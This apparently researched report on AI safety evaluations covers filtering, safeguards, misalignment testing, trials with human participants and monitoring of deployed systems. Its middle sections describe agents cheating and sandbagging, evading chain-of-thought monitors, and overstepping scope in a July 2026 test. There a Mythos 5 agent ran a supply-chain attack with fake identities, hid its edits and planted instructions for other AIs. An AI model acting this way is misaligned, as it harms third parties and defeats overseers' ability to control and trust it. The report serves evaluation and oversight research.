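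The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the further training needed to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 today, if the attacker already had suitable data. Filtering is much harder to undo than trained refusals, but undoing it is still cheap for someone with the right data and some technical skill. Scale AI and its academic partners reported a related weakness in biological models. Harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of a filtered model, where common techniques can recover it.

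Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which does relatively poorly on viral proteins even without a filter. They also trained for fewer steps than the original developers, and longer training would probably have made the filter more effective. Their tasks measure skill with viral proteins, and no benchmark yet translates that skill into a risk of harm. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sensitive data. Data controls look more promising after this study, because a model trained without a family of viruses did not gain skill with that family from training on others, but most of the relevant sequences are already public.

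### What a beatable safeguard is worth

Safeguards that experts always get past may do little to prevent misuse. A determined attacker will get past them too, and may post the method online, so that the next attacker doesn't have to find one. Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* calls refusal training and input filters "fragile", and says they could plausibly work only where the developer monitors how people use the model.

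The reply is that most attackers have limited time, and safeguards use it up. Clymer and colleagues express this in an equation. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of work to get those requests answered. The attacker's chance of success, *p*, is then the same as before but arrives later:

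*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers from an AI model, gets five a day, and then has a 10% chance of succeeding. Collecting the answers takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If 80% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 60, the average chance of success falls from 8% to 1%, even though every attacker could still collect the answers eventually.

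Monitoring adds protection even if it misses most suspicious requests. If a monitor flagged 5% of them, and each request carried the same independent risk, it would catch someone making 100 requests more than 99% of the time. In practice the risks aren't independent, because a method that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

A published universal jailbreak would reduce the extra time to almost nothing for everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by making the safeguards fail suddenly. The risk rose gradually and took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. A developer that responded within a month would have been in time. However, the researchers call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that the argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm or where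 the harm comes quickly. Cyber-attacks by agents look like such a case. GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished Zero Energy within a day, so responding within a month would be far too slow.

UK AISI makes the more modest claim that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems give defenders more time. This delay, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, can't last long after an open-weight model has the same ability.

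## Tests of harmful behaviour nobody asked for

Tests of safeguards involve a person who wants forbidden help, but a model can also do harm while working on a legitimate task. For example, it might break into a system its instructions don't cover because that looks like a way to finish the task. Researchers treat this as a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. AISI has had a particular reason to study alignment since July 2026, when agents in one of its own cyber tests targeted real people.

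### Ability and tendency

Testers measure a model's tendency to do something by giving it the opportunity without asking, whereas they measure its ability by asking it directly. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) described tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent".

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but its tendency to do it is a rate that varies with how hard the task is, what the instructions leave out, and whether anyone seems to be watching. Testers can therefore measure how often a model misbehaves in the situations they have tried, but not how often it misbehaves in general.

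Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, 20 runs would miss the behaviour 82% of the time and 100 runs would miss it 37% of the time. After *n* clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, so 100 clean runs only rule out rates above roughly 3%. That may not be enough for a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day, since even a 1% rate would mean about 100 incidents daily.

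The scenarios have to be realistic, because a model that recognises a test may avoid the harmful behaviour. Testers then change one feature at a time, such as the wording of a rule, to see what affects how often the behaviour occurs. A computer usually cannot tell good behaviour from bad by checking the end state, so someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. There are too many for people to read them all, so evaluators increasingly use other models to pick out which ones experts should see.

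Anthropic searched transcripts on a large scale after finding that its models had reached real systems during company tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would catch misbehaviour that leaves different traces.

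To monitor models, developers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, although mostly when testers told them to try. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra also relies less on written reasoning than earlier models, which leaves monitors less to read. A UK AISI red team attacks AI companies' internal monitors to find such weaknesses.

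### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies use their own models to write code, including code for AI safety research. A model that quietly damaged this research could leave its developers with faults they thought they had fixed. UK AISI's November 2025 work on misalignment covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 AISI published an update to its methods for testing whether more recent models would sabotage safety research.

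Sabotage is hard to tell from ordinary failure, because an agent that sets up an experiment badly may just be bad at setting up experiments. Testers can compare the agent's safety work with equally difficult work on a neutral subject. A drop in quality on the safety work alone would be suspicious. An agent that openly refuses the task holds up the research, but the researchers know that the work hasn't been done.

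In December 2025 the institute also published an adversarial evaluation of systems that monitor AI coding agents for sabotage. Such tests are useful while tests of models' tendencies are so immature, because they don't depend on knowing how likely sabotage is. If a monitor reliably catches agents trying to do damage, a company can get some use from a model whose intentions it can't establish.

### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

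On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. By the institute's definition, a model cheats when it pursues the goal of a task by doing something that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. CAISI has also researched agents that try to cheat, as mentioned earlier.

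Cheating makes capability scores too high, and they are hard to correct. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, but the transcripts show that it cheated in 10 of those 60. Counting the 10 as failures gives a score of 50%, but the model might have succeeded in some of them without cheating. Leaving them out gives 50 of 90, or about 56%, but this assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard runs. It probably cheats more when it is stuck, so its score without cheating is likely to be nearer 50%.

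Those ten runs make hacking skill harder to measure, but they are evidence about the model's tendencies. An agent that breaks a test's rules to reach its goal might also break an employer's rules.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, distorts scores in the other direction. A model might sandbag if it had learned or worked out that a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions. UK AISI evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team prepares models, some of which underperform on purpose, and another team tries to identify them. Such games rely on planted sandbagging, and a method that detects it may miss sandbagging that arose by itself in training.

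Only low scores can be doubted on the grounds of sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, so it could not have been hiding its ability to do so. Weak elicitation is also a more ordinary explanation for a low score. UK AISI's most troubling results of 2026 came from agents that went too far to reach a goal, which is the opposite of sandbagging.

### The July 2026 incident

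Four days after the report on cheating, agents in a routine UK AISI evaluation began acting against real targets. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

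According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The institute meant everything outside the range to be off limits, but did not tell the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. It called actions "unsanctioned" if they went beyond the test's intended limits, so some of these actions broke a limit that the agents had to infer.

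AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

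That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people trust and use. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and then used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people, and left hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them.

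On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. The activity had started on 25 July, but nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran.

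The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. They removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the model had contacted. The institute found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

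The behaviour was partly due to a mistake in the prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. A nearly impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its own findings on cheating were a reason to reconsider sooner.

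Other cases might have gone unnoticed for the same reason. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had searched around 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour, and that it would work with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

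The institute used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes tests with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. If the agent messages a software developer, for instance, a model writes the reply, and nothing the agent does can reach a real person. The testers asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and switched off its cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt if nothing intervened.

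GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had in July.

The smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If each model had 48 independent runs, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but on the same assumptions its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

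The testers then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. These attacks are stronger evidence of misalignment than the headline rate, because the agent was less likely to have misunderstood the boundary.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, and it might have prevented some of the attacks if a person had answered. But many companies run agents with nobody available to answer, and asking does little to restrain an agent that treats a vague reply as consent.

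OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because OpenAI was describing an overall result while UK AISI concentrated on one kind of failure with the classifiers off. A developer can also train a model not to repeat known failures, and the model will then do better on tests that resemble that training than it does elsewhere. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had constructed after training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

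OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks that UK AISI saw, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would experience. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, the institute said the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It thought isolating and monitoring agents might also be necessary, and that both measures might become less reliable as models improve.

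### Whether the model knows it is a test

The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra results. This is a form of evaluation awareness in which a model notices signs that its surroundings are artificial. A model that behaves well in such a test might do so only when observed. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, because attacking a developer the model believes is fictional seems less alarming than attacking a real one.

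It is difficult to hide the signs that a model is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Transformer reported that Astra's written reasoning referred much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's to being evaluated. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so this may understate how often it recognises a test.

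After the July incident, it was unclear how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published the institute's inquiry into this question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October. They rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation and examined how Mythos 5 reasoned about the people it was targeting.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. Agents on long tasks periodically compress their history into a summary and continue from it. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether proceeding would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

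The edits did not reduce the rate of attack. Mythos 5 often concluded that the target was part of the simulation, for reasons that did not support the conclusion. In other runs it said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but attacked anyway. The institute called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever allows the agent to continue. The institute's clearest evidence is that Mythos 5 never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that its targets were real.

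One objection is that the targets in these experiments were simulated, so a model that suspected this was correct. But the researchers were judging the model's reasons, and a model that reaches a convenient conclusion for bad reasons could do the same when the conclusion is false, as may have happened in July. The runs in which the model acknowledged the harm and attacked are harder to explain this way, although a model's answer to a direct question may not reliably show what it believes while working.

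Anthropic analysed the incident by replaying the transcript from a chosen point. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The replays started when the agent was already partway through the task, and only about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs in the original evaluation included any unsanctioned action. The comparison between models is more useful than the 83% alone because all the models started from the same point.

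Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were more aware of being evaluated. The answer affects how much to trust the newer models, because better training would mean the problem is shrinking, whereas greater awareness would mean the tests are getting worse at finding it. Evaluators could test this by removing clues that a scenario is artificial and checking whether the models attack more often.

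Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other providers. They recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right as a default, because otherwise a model could get any bad result discounted by writing that its situation isn't real, and a monitor that reads its reasoning could mistake a harmful action for a harmless one.

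### When the test is the hazard

In July the maintainer and the other people the agents contacted became part of a government experiment without agreeing to it. An evaluation of dangerous abilities combines a capable model, reduced safeguards and a difficult goal, which is more dangerous than what most customers have. According to the October findings, testers also cannot rely on an agent to stop when it learns that its target is real. The institute now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

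It promised finer control over what agents can reach on the internet, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes and the remaining work. Its incident report said that staff would have to justify internet access each time, while Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported a decision to run future evaluations without internet access. The Zero Energy tests published on 1 December ran with the internet off, as Mathur noted. They contained the router error described earlier, but with the internet off, a mistake in the set-up could not expose anyone outside.

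On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about a different case, the OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She requested a reply by 18 September. She did not mention the institute's own incident, although her question about reporting applies equally to a public body that tests dangerous models. The institute published its account of that incident voluntarily.

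Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but it also removes something that real attackers have. Simulating everything removes the danger to outsiders, but it gives a perceptive model more signs that the situation isn't real. Simulations also tend to cover failures that testers already know about. UK AISI based its Astra scenarios on earlier incidents, and it calls finding failures that no previous model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". In July, UK AISI found such a failure by accident, in an environment that it would no longer consider safe enough to use.

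## Experiments with human participants

Question sets and cyber ranges test a model working alone. Many harms depend just as much on the person using the model, who may not notice, for example, that a dish of cells is contaminated. Persuasion can only be measured with people, because the outcome is a change in somebody's mind. UK AISI and other organisations therefore run experiments in which some participants get AI and the rest don't.

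### How a randomised trial works

The researchers recruit people and randomly choose which of them get the AI. With enough people, talent, patience and experience are spread about evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated people might pick the AI and do better only because of their motivation.

The control group does the same task without AI. In studies of dangerous skills, this group usually has internet access, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. Researchers report the effect as a difference or a ratio. If 30% of participants succeed with AI and 20% succeed without it, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5.

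Researchers also register in advance which outcome they will use to answer the question. If AI had no effect and they measured 20 unrelated outcomes, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and they could be tempted to report that one. Where possible, the people who judge the results don't know which participants had access to AI.

The effect these experiments measure is usually called "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

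### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the team works at Active Site, an American research nonprofit. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

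The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Network blocks stopped them from messaging anyone for help. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for single tasks:

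| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four participants with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the main outcome shows no sign of a benefit. Success rates were higher with AI on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though some benefit was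 more likely than none. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The participants' chats suggest that AI helped with growing cells, for which it gave usable step-by-step instructions. The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner than the other group. For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands.

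Ethical constraints limited how closely the trial could resemble an attack. The participants produced a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial therefore measured laboratory skills, and is much weaker evidence of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

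Governments played a small part in the study. The advisory board included government experts, and the statistician used NIST's public source of random numbers to assign the groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the study along with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff of several AI companies helped design and run it. Two of the funders had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

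### What the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only about 6% of each group succeeded, so the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. For 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many.

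The result is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, but it is still useful because many experts had expected a large effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They also said that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

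The results of a trial like this depend on how people use the model as well as on what the model can do. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which could have helped them work out why an experiment was failing. More determined users might have got more out of the same models. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

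### UK AISI's studies of beginners

UK AISI found a much larger effect on planning. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a 54% success rate. If half the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%.

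The institute also reports that beginners in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped them, because participants decided how much to use it, and persistent people may both ask more questions and do better. In Active Site's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

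These results are compatible with Active Site's if AI helps people plan an experiment more than it helps them carry one out. For example, Active Site's AI group asked for its first materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. UK AISI said in 2025 that it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no laboratory trial with beginners. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare the two sets of results properly.

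### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study, because people can take part online in a few minutes and researchers can measure the effect immediately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), a study led by UK AISI and published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects. A government that monitored only the largest models could therefore miss a very persuasive smaller one.

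The researchers also checked 466,769 claims that the models made. Training or prompting that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

A second project compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments, with support from UK AISI, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A computer randomly matched each of them with an AI, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed something neutral. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings, compared with the neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them:

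| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters voted on which issues to argue, were paid for research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

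AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

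The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something neutral, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and Claude by about 21p.

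Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their policy proposals. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

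An effect of 1.9 points could matter in a close vote if AI reached enough people, but the experiments can't show that it would. The participants were paid to talk, whereas most people would probably ignore a stranger's political messages. But people who use chatbots every day might hear the same argument many times, and nobody has tested whether the effect accumulates. The human persuaders were also strangers, so friends or trusted doctors might do better against AI.

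Experiments on real votes would be hard to justify ethically, so the donations were the closest these experiments came to real behaviour, and they involved only £1. Ethics reviewers at Oxford and UK AISI approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent, though they weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. UK AISI does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared, because they often contain personal data and because people could use them, along with the results, to train more persuasive models.

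### Voters and office workers

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking something up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this use around the 2024 British general election. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that, in a survey of 2,499 adults, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

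The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political issues such as immigration and vaccines. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy in the *Science* study, because a chatbot can make more mistakes and still leave people better informed than before. But the trials covered short sessions with a few models in one country, and later models may behave differently.

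Similar trials can measure benefits. In the UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work*, published in February 2026, 500 people did office tasks with or without an AI model released in early 2025. Those with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. AI improved the quality of work on two tasks by 22–23% and cut the time spent on another by 42%, but made no measurable difference on a planning task.

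The planning result is the least certain because the AI graders that marked the work agreed least with human graders on that task, which makes a real effect harder to detect. If each person did one task, each group had only about 62 people per task. The institute calls the results preliminary and says it can't tell whether gains on single tasks would make whole occupations more productive.

### Keeping up with new models

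The participants in Active Site's trial started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3 and several other models. They got GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants probably had more help than the public could get. But the results came out six months after the trial ended, and by the end of 2026 most of the models were about a year and a half old. Open-weight models probably match them now, so anyone can get similar help without safeguards.

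A finding that AI gave little help goes out of date faster than a finding that it gave a lot. Newer models could give beginners much more help than those of mid-2025, so the biology result is weak evidence about present risk. The persuasion study used models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have also replaced. The replacements are unlikely to be less persuasive unless developers train them to be.

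The biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR says money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials, because this one took four people more than a year. Four frontier models came out during the trial, and a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Some researchers test models with human participants before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that compared using an unreleased model with using the internet for tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. After checking each registrant by hand, including their fields of study, they had 527 usable red teams. Recruitment alone could therefore take much of the time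 before a release.

METR's co-author suggests running a large trial about every six months, with several models at once. Companies would keep using quicker tests for each release and strengthen their safeguards if a trial found a problem. Adding a model to a trial is cheap because most of the cost is fixed. Government institutes could run the trials themselves. This would mean accepting a few months of extra risk between trials. The plan would not work for open-weight models, because developers can't strengthen those models' safeguards after release.

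## Evidence from systems in use, incidents and expert judgement

In trials and tests, researchers choose the situations a model faces. After release, people connect models to their own email, databases and payment systems, and ask for things that nobody thought to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same request each time, and that a controlled test can't reproduce the variety of real use. Governments therefore also study how people use AI and what goes wrong, and ask developers and experts what they know.

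### What agents can reach

An agent can act on the world only through its tools. An agent that can read a bank balance may misreport it, but it can't lose the money unless it also has a payment tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AISI study, uses the tools that developers publish as evidence of what agents are doing.

Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents from different companies use the same tools. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. Of these, 19,388 were genuine and clearly described, and together they offered 177,436 tools.

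A language model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and matched each to a kind of work. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on what a tool does and 78% of the time on the kind of work, although they often disagreed with each other about the kind of work. To estimate use, Stein counted downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

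About two-thirds of the tools were for software development and other IT work, and servers for that work received 90% of downloads. Tools for business management and finance made up 18% of the total, but their servers received only 5% of downloads. The clearest trend was towards tools that act:

| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads going to tools that change something | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
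| Share of new servers written with help from AI | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| All public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |

Most of the growth in action tools came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are hard to regulate by type, because the same browser tool can fetch a useful file or malware. Payment servers seem to have only kept pace with the general growth in tools. Their number grew about 34-fold, while the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold.

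Downloads are a rough guide to use. Someone may install a server and never run it, and the data leave out companies' private tools and the connectors built into chatbots. Stein also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading a page and nine for clicking and typing, each download adds nine uses of action tools, so part of the trend may reflect how developers package their tools. But the trend was also strong among servers from registered companies, where the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

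The method is mainly useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did. UK AISI has been working with the Bank of England on using this kind of monitoring to spot automated payments. The method will become less useful if agents start writing private tools whenever they need them.

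### What monitoring misses

The American report on monitoring, AI 800-4, covers problems that counting tools can't reveal. In April and May 2025, CAISI held three workshops for people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and it also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six topics: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects.

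Rao and colleagues found that no accepted standard tells an organisation what to monitor or what to do when something looks wrong. A developer also may not know how a customer uses its model, and the customer can't see how the developer trained it. Logs could fill some of these gaps, but they often contain personal data. Companies also have reasons to keep problems quiet, including competition and the risk of lawsuits.

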